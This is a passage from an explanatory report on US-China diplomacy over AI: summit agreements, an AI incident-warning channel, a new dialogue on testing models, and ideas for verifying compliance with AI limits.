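The United States and China are a long way from any such arrangement. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then America's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits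 as a trap. Even so, the two presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, though there are no known arrangements for verifying that promise.

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At their Washington summit in September they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two leaders didn't specify which incidents would count or what information they would share.

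In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established an AI dialogue and that he expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither government seems to have publicly proposed a way to verify the other's compliance with any limit on AI.

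An exchange of testing methods could still lead to some practical work on verification. American and Chinese engineers could test proofs and network taps on a model whose weights are already public, such as Maverick. Neither side would have to risk a secret model, and both would learn how often checks done in good faith fail before a real accusation depended on the answer.
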